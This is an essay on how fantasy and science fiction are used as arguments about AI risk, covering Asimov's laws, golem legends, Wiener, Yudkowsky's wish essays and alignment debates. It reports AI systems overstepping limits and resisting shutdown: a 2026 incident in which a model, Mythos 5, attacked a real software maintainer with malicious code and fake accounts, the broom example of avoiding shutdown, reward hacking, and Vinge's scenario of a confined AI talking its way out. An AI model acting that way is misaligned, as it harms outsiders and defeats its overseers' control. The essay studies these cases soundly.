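# Fantasy and science fiction as sources of intuition in debates about AI risk

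## How a story can serve as an argument about AI

People who debate the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often use fiction to make their case. They compare AI systems to the golem of Jewish legend, Isaac Asimov's robots, the machines of the *Terminator* films or Tolkien's Ring, and draw conclusions from the comparison about what engineers should build and what governments should forbid. People argued this way before AI existed, and people on every side of the debate do so now, including some who object to the practice.

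Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opens *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay on AI's dangers, with a scene from *Contact*, the film of Carl Sagan's novel. An international panel asks an astronomer who may represent humanity before an alien civilisation what single question she would ask the aliens. She would ask how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei writes that his mind keeps going back to the scene. He takes his title from it, returns to Sagan in his closing pages, and heads his section on AI systems that escape control with a line spoken by HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yet a few paragraphs after the *Contact* scene, he complains that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction".

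*AI risk* is the possibility that advanced AI causes very large harm, through its own actions or those of the people who control it. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good. It can fail because of a *misspecified goal*, which leaves out something its author cares about, or because the system acquires an *instrumental goal*, which helps with almost any final aim, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them.

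People disagree about whether AI could threaten human survival, and much of the debate has taken place outside academic journals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical review, found hardly any scholarly work that systematically developed the sceptical side, so it took its three sceptical arguments from the popular media. In popular debate, a film is often the only reference both sides know.

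Another, simpler reason for the reliance on fiction is that for decades nobody had a dangerous machine to look at. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, began with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of the science fiction magazines before turning to the electronic computer. The machines it described were modest. A checkers program could beat its maker, Arthur Samuel of IBM, but no chess program played much better than an advanced novice. Burck's readers had already picked up their fear of intelligent machines from stories, and nobody could have got it from watching those programs.

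The British mathematician I. J. Good supported the fear with an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If a machine far surpassed every human in every intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could then design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made the point, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." According to Good's own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints along with the passage, the paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Good credits novelists with noticing the possibility, but he supports it with two premises that don't depend on any novel.

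In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected machines of greater than human intelligence to make the future impossible to describe. He wrote that perhaps it was science fiction writers "who felt the first concrete impact", because their trade was to write specific stories about what technology might do. They had once set their wilder fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they found that careful extrapolation ran into "an opaque wall" much sooner. Vinge treated their inability to imagine anything past that point as a sign of the change he expected. This is an odd kind of evidence, and it depends on the writers having tried to extrapolate honestly.

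People still use films to argue about AI risk, although researchers can now observe real AI systems. Amodei lists deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating by hacking software environments among the behaviours that these systems have already shown. In September 2026, *Cineplexity* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026), a segment for the American broadcaster NPR, reviewed the history of killer AI in cinema under a headline crediting Hollywood with having seen the apocalypse coming. Less than two weeks later, Rojas (2026) presented a disagreement about alignment as a choice between two films. *Forget Skynet* proposes HAL as a better warning than Skynet, the hostile network of the *Terminator* films, because the real danger may be an AI that does not understand people.

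### Five uses of a story

A speaker can use the same film as an illustration, an analogy, a thought experiment, a forecast or a slogan, and how much the film has to get right depends on how the speaker uses it.

A story serves as an illustration when the speaker already has an argument and picks the story to make it easy to picture. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to beginners, matches fables and films to particular failures of alignment in this way, and tells readers to take the comparisons "as illustrations rather than arguments". The only requirement is that things go wrong in the story for the reason the argument gives. If deleting the story weakens the argument, the story was serving as a premise.

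To argue by analogy is to infer that two cases alike in several respects are probably alike in one more. This works only when the shared features are the ones that produce the outcome. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons raises the same difficulty, but nuclear weapons have a real history, while a novelist chooses how the story ends. The ending applies to the real world only where it follows from the story's premise for reasons that would hold outside the book, and anyone using the story as an argument has to state those reasons.

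A thought experiment is an imagined case that a writer builds to draw out a judgement. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this an *intuition pump*. Vinge's paper uses one against a proposal to confine a superintelligence and use only its answers. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with masters outside who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would last about half a minute for the masters. Vinge has little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also open the door.

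The case must contain everything the judgement depends on, and one way to check is to vary the details. If the prisoner thinks only twice as fast as the captors, rather than a million times as fast, escape looks much less certain, as it should, since Vinge's point is about speed. If the prisoner has no wish to leave, the conclusion no longer follows, which shows that the reader had been supplying a human motive that Vinge never attributed to the machine. A defender could argue that freedom is an instrumental goal for nearly any capable system. That may well be right, but it is a further premise that the story of the locked house doesn't support.

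Vinge also made a forecast that readers can check. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. A story offered as a forecast has to meet the same standard, but each added detail makes the whole less probable while making the story more convincing. The author needs to say how likely the events are and what might happen instead.

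Finally, a slogan supports no conclusion. "Skynet" in a headline stands for a position that the writer doesn't state. This works if readers attach the same position to the word as the writer does, but they may not. One reader may think of machines that hate us, while another thinks of a military network that nobody could switch off. Slogans can still matter. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) treats narratives about AI risk as constraints on what governments decide and do.

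People misunderstand each other when a speaker uses a story for one purpose and the listener assumes another. For example, a researcher mentions a film to illustrate a point about shutdown, but the listener takes it as a forecast and replies that killer robots are absurd. They then discuss robots instead of shutdown.

### The case against fictional evidence

The error of treating events in a story as if they were observations about the world is usually called *generalizing from fictional evidence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, gave it that name in 2007. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* begins with the complaint that, more than half the time he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing people brought up was *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thinks a film can distort people's reasoning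 even if they don't believe it.

He begins by arguing that writers pick events that will hold an audience, which likely events often won't. He draws here on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who reasons in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if people's sense of which futures are realistic comes from television, films and novels, they will overrate futures that make good stories because those feel familiar. Bostrom calls this *good-story bias*. His example is the sudden extinction of humanity, without warning and with no successor. This may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat back an army of robots, but hardly anyone films it because it would be dull to watch. Bostrom advises raising one's confidence in boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones.

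Bostrom thought that correcting for good-story bias would move probability from filmable catastrophes to unfilmable ones, and might raise the total. Sceptics sometimes draw nearly the opposite conclusion and dismiss AI risk altogether because it sounds like a film. A weakness of Bostrom's argument is that it starts from a supposition. He offers no measurement of how far films shape people's expectations, and he describes the research on how people misjudge risks in general as ambiguous.

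Yudkowsky argues that correcting for drama would not be enough, because stories also contain unsupported details. A novelist has to choose the hero's weapon even where a forecaster could say "I don't know". Yudkowsky parodies a story that keeps the uncertainty, in which a spaceman's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A real story presents all such guesses as facts, and a short title like "*The Matrix*" then makes them sound like a single idea.

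He measures the evidence this requires in bits. A 100-bit proposition is one possibility among 2^100, roughly 10^30, and each bit of evidence doubles the odds in its favour. After 98 bits the odds have risen to 1 to 4. Seven more bits bring them to 32 to 1, which is near certainty. Almost all of the evidence is therefore needed to make a possibility worth a yes-or-no question, and someone who asks "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step. The figure of 100 is only an example, and the reasoning would be the same with 40.

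A story also narrows the rest of the conversation. Somebody who starts from *The Matrix* thinks about marching robot armies, us against them, and who will win. They overlook how many different kinds of mind an AI might have, how much depends on the starting conditions, and why something cleverer than people would be hard to predict. Even a person who rejects the film ends up discussing the questions it raises. Yudkowsky compares the journalist's question "Will the future be like *2001*, or will it be like *A.I.*?" to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. He supposes that a two-hour film must harm judgement a good deal, since a single word can change people's estimates, but he cites no experiment with films.

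Yudkowsky's most persuasive evidence is a mistake of his own. In a discussion of brain-computer interfaces, someone cited a character from Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, an advanced traveller who did not seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realized that he was treating fictional events as if they had happened. The most one could say was that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's best guess about the future. The novel therefore provides some evidence, but only about what Vinge thought.

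### How much a story should move a probability

Good was a statistician of the Bayesian school, in which one starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in, and his method shows how little a story usually weighs. The rule is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose someone thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that a studio has made a film about it. If the studio would have made the film in either case, because films about robot wars make money, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. However good the film is, the odds stay at 1 to 9 and the probability stays at 10%.

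The ratio can differ from 1. Suppose the author knows the field well and would be twice as likely to write the story if the danger were real. The odds then become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. If writers avoid the most likely scenarios because those are dull, the ratio falls below 1, and the film should make a viewer slightly less worried about the scenario it shows.

Counting films is also misleading. Ten independent stories, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the 10% probability to about 41%. But if nine of the ten imitate the first, they add no evidence, and the probability should rise only to about 12%. Killer-robot films plainly imitate one another, so their number is weak evidence about killer robots.

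### What fiction can supply instead

This arithmetic fails when the starting probability is zero, because no evidence can change it. An article on Good in Gizmodo reports that he gave God's existence a small positive probability for this reason, although he disbelieved in God. A scenario that nobody has thought of is in much the same position, since it is not on the list and so gets no weight.

Wei Dai's reply to Yudkowsky, *fictional evidence vs fictional insight* (2010), defends fiction on roughly this ground. Dai accepts that stories give little evidence but holds that they can still give insight, mainly by suggesting hypotheses that the reader had not considered and that deserve more than a negligible probability. A perfect reasoner would already have considered every hypothesis and would not need such insight, but people have limited time and mental capacity. Some readers who replied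 to Dai were less sure. One thought that in a sane world such hypotheses would come from serious analysis of what could happen, not from asking what setting would suit an entertaining plot. Another had once taken from Orwell's *1984* a perspective that felt amazingly useful, but later decided that it had mostly led to excessive paranoia.

Dai and Yudkowsky agree that a story is poor evidence. They disagree about fiction's role at the earlier stage, when people decide what to think about, where Dai finds it useful and Yudkowsky finds it most harmful. History gives both of them some support. In 1965 Good had to look to science fiction to find others discussing the same idea, which favours Dai. The sober analysis of the time was also not always reliable. Samuel assured Burck that people would necessarily stay in control, because a machine could do nothing until someone had shown it how to proceed.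 But Amodei now describes training an AI system as closer to "growing" something than to "building" it. None of the tales in Burck's opening paragraph dealt with training either, which favours Yudkowsky.

An invented case is good enough for at least three purposes. One is to show that something is possible. If an opponent claims that a machine which does exactly as it is told *cannot* cause harm, one coherent counterexample defeats the claim, even if it is invented and improbable. Philosophers often use thought experiments this way. This use is limited because a plot can be coherent on the page and still be impossible in the world, as in many time-travel stories.

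An invented case can also expose a hidden premise. Vinge's example of the locked house shows that the proposal to confine an AI depends on an unstated assumption that its guards could judge its advice.

Fiction can also supply a concept. One reader who replied to Dai got an early idea of an agent that pursues a goal efficiently from Gully Foyle, the relentless hero of the novel *The Stars My Destination*, and thought this had later made it easier to grasp an optimising process with nothing human about it. However, concepts from fiction tend to bring incidental details of the story with them. Yudkowsky's example is that people who have seen the Borg, the part-machine characters in *Star Trek*, expect anyone with a brain implant to be cold and to walk with heavy steps.

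Most of these uses can be assessed by asking what the text says, what the speaker is using it to prove, and which of its premises do and do not carry over to real AI systems. The *Contact* scene contains a question to the aliens but no reply. Amodei uses it to present AI as a test that a technological species must pass to reach maturity. The premise that carries over is that a society can gain power faster than it learns to handle it. The aliens, who in the film prove that a species can survive the test, do not carry over. The word "adolescence" also implies that growing up is unavoidable. Amodei does believe that, but he argues for it separately, from the simplicity of the recipe for powerful AI and the rivalry between companies and between states, and that argument does not depend on Sagan's novel.

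## The golem, the monkey's paw and the enchanted broom: instructions carried out too literally

People usually explain misspecified goals to newcomers with stories about magical servants and granted wishes. One of the best-known servants is the golem, a human figure that a rabbi shapes from clay and brings to life with holy words. The European Parliament mentioned it in the opening of a 2017 resolution on robots. *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?*, in the Atlanta Jewish Times, illustrates the alignment problem with a golem that lacks the common sense to carry out its orders properly, although the golem in the oldest texts receives no orders.

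### The versions of the golem

Sefaria's *The Golem* reprints a Talmud passage in which a sage named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Rabbi Zeira speaks to the man, gets no reply, concludes that he comes from the sages and tells him to return to his dust. *Brave New Golems*, in the Jewish Review of Books, follows the historian Gershom Scholem in describing golem-making in medieval France and Germany as mainly a mystical exercise. The mystic wanted to contemplate God's creative power, not to gain a servant, and the figure dissolved as soon as the ritual had served its purpose.

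Storytellers began to credit particular rabbis with creating golems in the early modern period, but The New Atlantis (2013) notes that they very rarely described trouble controlling one. The version most people now have in mind reached its full form only in the twentieth century. It is about Judah Loew, a sixteenth-century rabbi of Prague known as the Maharal. In the National Library of Israel's retelling, *The Maharal's Robot*, Loew built a golem from clay and put the name of God in its mouth. The golem could not speak, and it protected the city's Jews from attack. Loew put it to rest before each Sabbath, but one Friday he forgot. The golem grew, flew into a rage and rampaged until Loew ran out of the synagogue and tore the name from its mouth.

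Even Loew's link to the golem is disputed. In *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, Leiman describes a Brooklyn rabbi who held that the story of Loew making a golem first appeared in a 1909 book by Yudel Rosenberg. An anonymous notice in a rabbinic journal replied with six supposed proofs that Loew did make one.

Loew's golem becomes dangerous because it is strong and Loew skips the routine precaution of switching it off one Friday. Nobody has given it an instruction that day, so the tale is not about a badly worded goal or an instruction taken too literally. It illustrates a dangerous system whose safety depends on a person remembering to switch it off. The tale ends happily only because the golem lets Loew get close enough to reach its mouth.

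### Wiener's literal-minded magic

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, found such stories in fairy tales. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) tried to refute the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. Samuel gave Burck much the same assurance four years later. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program like Samuel's. It came to beat its maker after spending ten to twenty hours reviewing past games and changing the weight it gave to each feature of a position.

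Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything such a machine did, but he worried that they would understand it too late. An off switch would be of little use if the operator did not know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

He then turned to the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed to maximise output could bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy. Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns to wage nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting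 enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win by those rules.

Wiener thought these cases resembled many tales in which magic is "literal-minded". In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple acquire a talisman that grants three wishes, and they wish for £200. An official from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed him and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. They wish him back, a ghost knocks at the door, and they use the last wish to send it away.

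The monkey's paw is a poor example of literal-mindedness. The couple could have received £200 in many harmless ways, and a servant that only followed instructions would have had no reason to kill their son to provide it. In Jacobs's story, the holy man who enchanted the paw wanted to teach people not to interfere with fate. Wiener's other example, the genie whom a fisherman frees in the *Arabian Nights*, fits even less well, because the genie has vowed to kill his rescuer and no wish has gone wrong. Someone who argues from these two stories introduces an assumption of hostility that the argument about machines neither requires nor supports.

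The bottle factory example does not have this flaw. Its machine is told to produce as much as possible, which is almost certain to be more than the owner can sell. The harm comes from maximizing one quantity while ignoring the rest. Wiener also limited his conclusion to machines that act too fast or too irrevocably for people to interrupt. People who use such a machine, he wrote, had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In a slow machine, an imperfect purpose is only a nuisance, because somebody will notice and correct it.

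Wiener took up the same tales in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, where he called the machine the modern counterpart of the Prague golem. He argued that a learning machine set to win a game will pursue victory according to the rules and disregard everything else. In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) quotes, he warned that the future would be no "comfortable hammock" in which people could lie back while robot slaves waited on them. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, which hosted much of the later alignment debate, notes that the 1960 article overlaps strongly with that debate.

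### Scholem names a computer

In 1963 the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, finished a new computer to replace its first, and Gershom Scholem suggested calling it Golem Aleph, or Golem Number One. Chaim Pekeris, who had led the construction of the first machine, agreed to the name if Scholem would come to the dedication and explain it.

Scholem gave the speech on 17 June 1965, according to the National Library of Israel, which reproduces a newspaper cutting from that April beside its account of the naming. Lilla, in *Ignorance and Bliss*, wrongly dates the speech to 1969, which would have been six years after the machine was ready. The publication dates may explain the error, since Scholem's *Der Golem von Prag und der Golem von Rehovot* appeared in German in 1970 and the English collection *The Messianic Idea in Judaism and Other Essays on Jewish Spirituality* in 1971.

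Most of the speech was playful. Scholem said that the old golem had been brought to life with the twenty-two Hebrew letters and that the new one needed only a zero and a one, a simplification he thought the old mystics would have welcomed. He also predicted that computers would shrink, whereas the golem of Prague had grown before its rampage. He doubted that the old golem could correct its mistakes, and he congratulated the engineers on a machine that seemed able to learn and improve itself. Wiener had seen the danger in that same ability. Scholem closed with a request to the golem and its creator: "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

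### Wishes without a malicious genie

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) tells a wish story without a hostile wish-granter. The reader imagines sitting in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their elderly mother trapped inside. They have a device called an Outcome Pump, which has no mind and understands no language. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, and the user can set a different probability of a reset for each outcome.

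In effect, the pump multiplies the natural probability of each outcome by the chance that no reset follows it. If heads on a fair coin brings a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The user in the story shows the pump a photograph of the mother and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. An explosion might naturally be a thousand times less likely than a rescue by firefighters, but it becomes the more likely outcome if the greater distance makes it more than a thousand times as likely to avoid a reset.

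If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user can add another rule in advance, like the laws that govern Asimov's robots, but Yudkowsky thinks they would have to keep adding rules until they had a table of their judgements on every possible course of events. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He argues that a description of everything a person values would be finite but not short. A human rescuer can act on the words "get my mother out" without hearing the rest of that description, because blowing up the building would never occur to them.

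This argument is stronger than the monkey's paw because it explains why the bad outcome happens. It applies only to powerful devices, and Yudkowsky himself exempts genies that are neither very strong nor very clever. The pump also cannot describe its plan before carrying it out. If it could, a user who heard the word "explosion" would refuse. That safeguard would fail only if the description were incomplete or dishonest, which is a different problem from a badly worded wish.

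Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses King Midas for the same purpose in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and it does, including his food, his drink and his family. The wish does the damage without anyone twisting it. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask, to watch how people behave and to accept correction. In Russell's telling Midas dies in misery, but in Ovid's the god Bacchus takes pity on him and tells him how to wash the gift away. The two versions differ in whether anyone can undo the wish, which was Wiener's condition.

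### The broom in numbers

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, put the broom into mathematical form in a 2017 talk at Google. He used the version in Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice and wants a cauldron filled. Suppose the broom chooses whatever action has the highest expected utility, and that utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is then

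1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

so the broom's whole task is to raise the probability that the cauldron is full. It can never be quite certain of this. Its eyes might deceive it, or the cauldron might have a slow leak. If it is 99% sure and one more bucket would make it 99.9% sure, the bucket adds 0.009 to expected utility. Water on the floor subtracts nothing, because the goal does not mention the floor. The broom pours.

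Each extra bucket is worth less than the one before, but still something. The table assumes that each one removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, and its last column shows the effect if Mickey also penalizes the broom 0.001 per bucket.

| Extra buckets | P(full) | Gain from the latest bucket | Gain after a charge of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | | |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |
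| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 | −0.00091 |

Without a penalty for each bucket, the gain from pouring another shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so stopping is never the better choice. With even a tiny penalty, the broom pours one extra bucket and stops, which prevents the flood, provided that Mickey thought to include the penalty. But because the penalty applies only to buckets, it would not discourage the broom from locking everyone out of the room if that gave it the same certainty.

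The same arithmetic applies to an off switch. If Mickey is about to stop the broom at 0.99 and it could reach 0.999 by getting past him, then getting past him is worth 0.009, as much as the bucket. Staying switched on has become an instrumental goal, although nobody specified it. Mickey might try to fix this by giving the broom some utility for being switched off. If he gives more than the broom can expect from pouring, its best plan is to provoke him into stopping it, and if he gives less, its best plan is still to prevent him. The broom is indifferent only when the two amounts are exactly equal, and the amount needed changes as the cauldron fills.

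Another possible fix is to count the job as done once the broom is 95% sure it has finished. The broom then has no reason to pour again, just as a thermostat stops heating once it reaches the set temperature. But this rule treats all plans that reach 95% as equally good, including one that floods the room on the way.

The calculation proves something about a machine that maximises an explicit score, but it does not show that engineers will build one. Engineers do write explicit scores when they train AI systems by reward. Among observed behaviours, Amodei lists cheating in which a system hacks its software environment. This looks like the broom's conduct, since the system gets a high score without producing the result that the score was supposed to measure. But a system that has learned from a score does not necessarily keep calculating it, as the broom does.

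### Whether understanding the wish is enough

If someone asks a current language model how to fill a cauldron, its instructions will include stopping when the cauldron is full. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, from which it learns what people usually mean by what they say. Critics of the broom and genie comparisons therefore object that a servant who misunderstands the purpose of a request misrepresents the AI systems people actually use.

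An older form of this objection held that an AI told to be friendly would either fail to understand the instruction, and so be too stupid to be dangerous, or understand it, and so be friendly. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, answered in 2013 with an essay whose title, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, has become the standard short reply. A very intelligent system would know what people meant, perhaps better than they did, because an accurate picture of the world includes what people mean. It would act on that knowledge only if its goals already gave it a reason to. Wiener had seen a similar problem in slavery. Masters want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and he supposed that many Greek philosophers had ended up running the affairs of the Romans who owned them.

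In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett makes a version of the argument that Bensinger's reply does not answer. It concerns a narrower task than understanding human values, which he calls value identification: producing a function that people can consult and that reports how good any outcome is. He explicitly does not accuse MIRI of having thought that AIs would fail to understand human values. He also grants that understanding is not enough for value identification, since an AI that understands values might lie about them or stay silent. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did answer, and he judged its answers about as good as a person's. He thought that if the complexity of human values was supposed to make such a function hard to obtain, and developers had now more or less obtained one, that part of the problem had turned out easier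 than MIRI's writings implied.

Yudkowsky rejects this reading of his work. In a note added to the essay on wishes in May 2024, he says it is about how much has to go into an AI's values and makes no claim about what a superintelligence could predict or understand. On that account, GPT-4's good answers don't weaken his argument, because nobody has shown how to make a system pursue the values it can describe. The 2007 text partly supports him. The pump fails because it lacks the user's values, and a pump with a perfect knowledge of ethics and the same distance setting would still blow up the building. However, much of the essay's force comes from how hopeless it seems to write those values down, and a model that can judge plans on request makes that look much less hopeless.

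The remaining disagreement is partly about how good the judge has to be. Most plans that people ask about are ordinary, but a powerful optimiser would also search through strange ones and pick whichever scored highest. If a judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, that is a respectable error rate for an adviser. But a search through a million harmful plans would turn up about a thousand that the judge approves, and some of them may outscore every harmless plan. Barnett's claim therefore holds for a system that submits a few sensible proposals to the judge, but is much less secure for one that searches for whatever the judge will score highest.

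*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a later essay, argues that the order in which language models learn gives some reason to doubt that their motives will turn out wholly alien. The models have to grasp concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, before developers do much to shape their behaviour. The essay also accepts Bensinger's point that a system can know what such words mean without being motivated by them.

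### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

An incident in July 2026 let researchers look for this gap in a real system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

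Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then reconstructed the moment before the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let Mythos 5 continue the task from each edited summary, with simulated responses in place of the internet. They also asked it separately whether the attack would be within scope and whether it would harm anyone. After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After sixteen edits, it still attacked in every run they observed.

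They found a similar gap in six of the seven models they tested this way, though its size depended on the wording. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all made by Anthropic.

This is good evidence against the idea that a model which can recognise harm will therefore avoid it. It is weaker evidence for Bensinger's genie. Mythos 5 often claimed mid-task that the maintainer was simulated, and its reasons were bad. It inferred that the maintainer must be an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that let the model continue working. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive was to finish the task, though they admit that their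 evidence about the cause is indirect. A genie that did not care about the maintainer would not have needed to persuade itself that he was not real. But the models discussed possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, so in many cases they offered no excuse.

Mythos 5 attacked far less often when the researchers added a section to the summary explicitly ordering it not to, going ahead in only three of 25 runs. Any attack after such an order is alarming, but the order did far more to prevent attacks than the sixteen pieces of evidence that would have led a considerate person not to attack. In this respect the model did behave rather like the literal servant in the old stories, which obeys orders but disregards what people would obviously want.

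The results are also relevant to Barnett's proposal to consult a model's judgement. A second system could ask the model the question about harm before each risky step and block the step if the model answered yes. This check would have caught the attack with the sixteen edits in place, but it would often have failed with the original summary, because Mythos 5 tended to answer that the maintainer was part of the exercise.

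Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges to find out how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. When Mythos 5 did not try, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as a failure to create an account, while the reasoning of Anthropic's newer models mostly mentioned harm or the limits of the task. Suspicion of an alignment test also appeared far more often in the newer models' reasoning than in Mythos 5's, where it appeared in 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models behaved better or were only better at recognising a test.

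## Asimov's robots and the idea of safety by rules

Mythos 5 attacked much less often when researchers explicitly ordered it not to, so one might hope to write all the necessary orders in advance and build them into every machine. The most famous version of this idea is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he introduced in a 1942 short story. Many of his later robot stories are about how the laws go wrong.

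### What Asimov was answering

Asimov said he had grown tired of stories in which people build a robot and it destroys them. He traced the plot to Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), and called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex".

Neither work quite fits his description. Shelley's Victor Frankenstein runs away from his creature as soon as it wakes because he finds it hideous. The creature learns to speak and read, looks for company, and starts killing only after people have driven it away. Victor agrees to make it a companion but then destroys her, and the creature kills his closest friend and his bride. Someone who cites the novel as a reason never to build AI has to assume that Victor's mistake was making the creature, but the plot gives at least as much support to the view that his mistake was taking no responsibility for it.

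The play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. A factory sells artificial workers made of synthetic flesh, governments buy them as soldiers, and one of the factory's scientists alters some of them to be more like people. The robots rise up and kill every human except one. The commercial and military motives apply easily to AI. But the uprising depends on the robots being able to resent their masters, so anyone who predicts an AI revolt from the play needs a separate reason to expect AI to be resentful.

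Asimov replied as an engineer might. People put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs, he argued, so they would build safeguards into robots too. In paraphrase, his safeguards are:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

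In the stories, the manufacturer builds these laws so deeply into a robot's brain that no robot can choose to ignore them.

### How the laws misfire

The 1942 story "Runaround" takes place on Mercury. Two men need selenium to repair the equipment that protects their station from the sun, and one of them casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some. Hours later they find it circling the selenium pool and reciting comic verse. Gas near the pool could damage the robot. Because Speedy was expensive, the manufacturer had strengthened its Third Law, while the casual order gave the Second Law little force. Near the pool the danger drives the robot away, and farther out the order draws it back.

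Speedy gets stuck where the pull of the order equals the push of the danger. Suppose the order pulls with a constant strength of 4, and the danger pushes back with a strength of 20 divided by the distance from the pool in metres. The two balance five metres from the pool, since 20 ÷ 5 = 4. The men try to drive the robot back to them by releasing more gas. If this raises the 20 to 32, the balance moves out to eight metres and the robot circles there instead, which is roughly what happens in the story. Finally one of the men walks out into the deadly sunlight, and Speedy comes to rescue him because the First Law outweighs everything else.

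The wording of the laws suggests a strict ranking in which obedience always comes before self-preservation. A robot that followed such a ranking would have gone straight to the pool and perhaps ruined itself to carry out a casual order. Speedy gets stuck because its brain weighs the laws against each other, and because it doesn't know that the men will die without the selenium.

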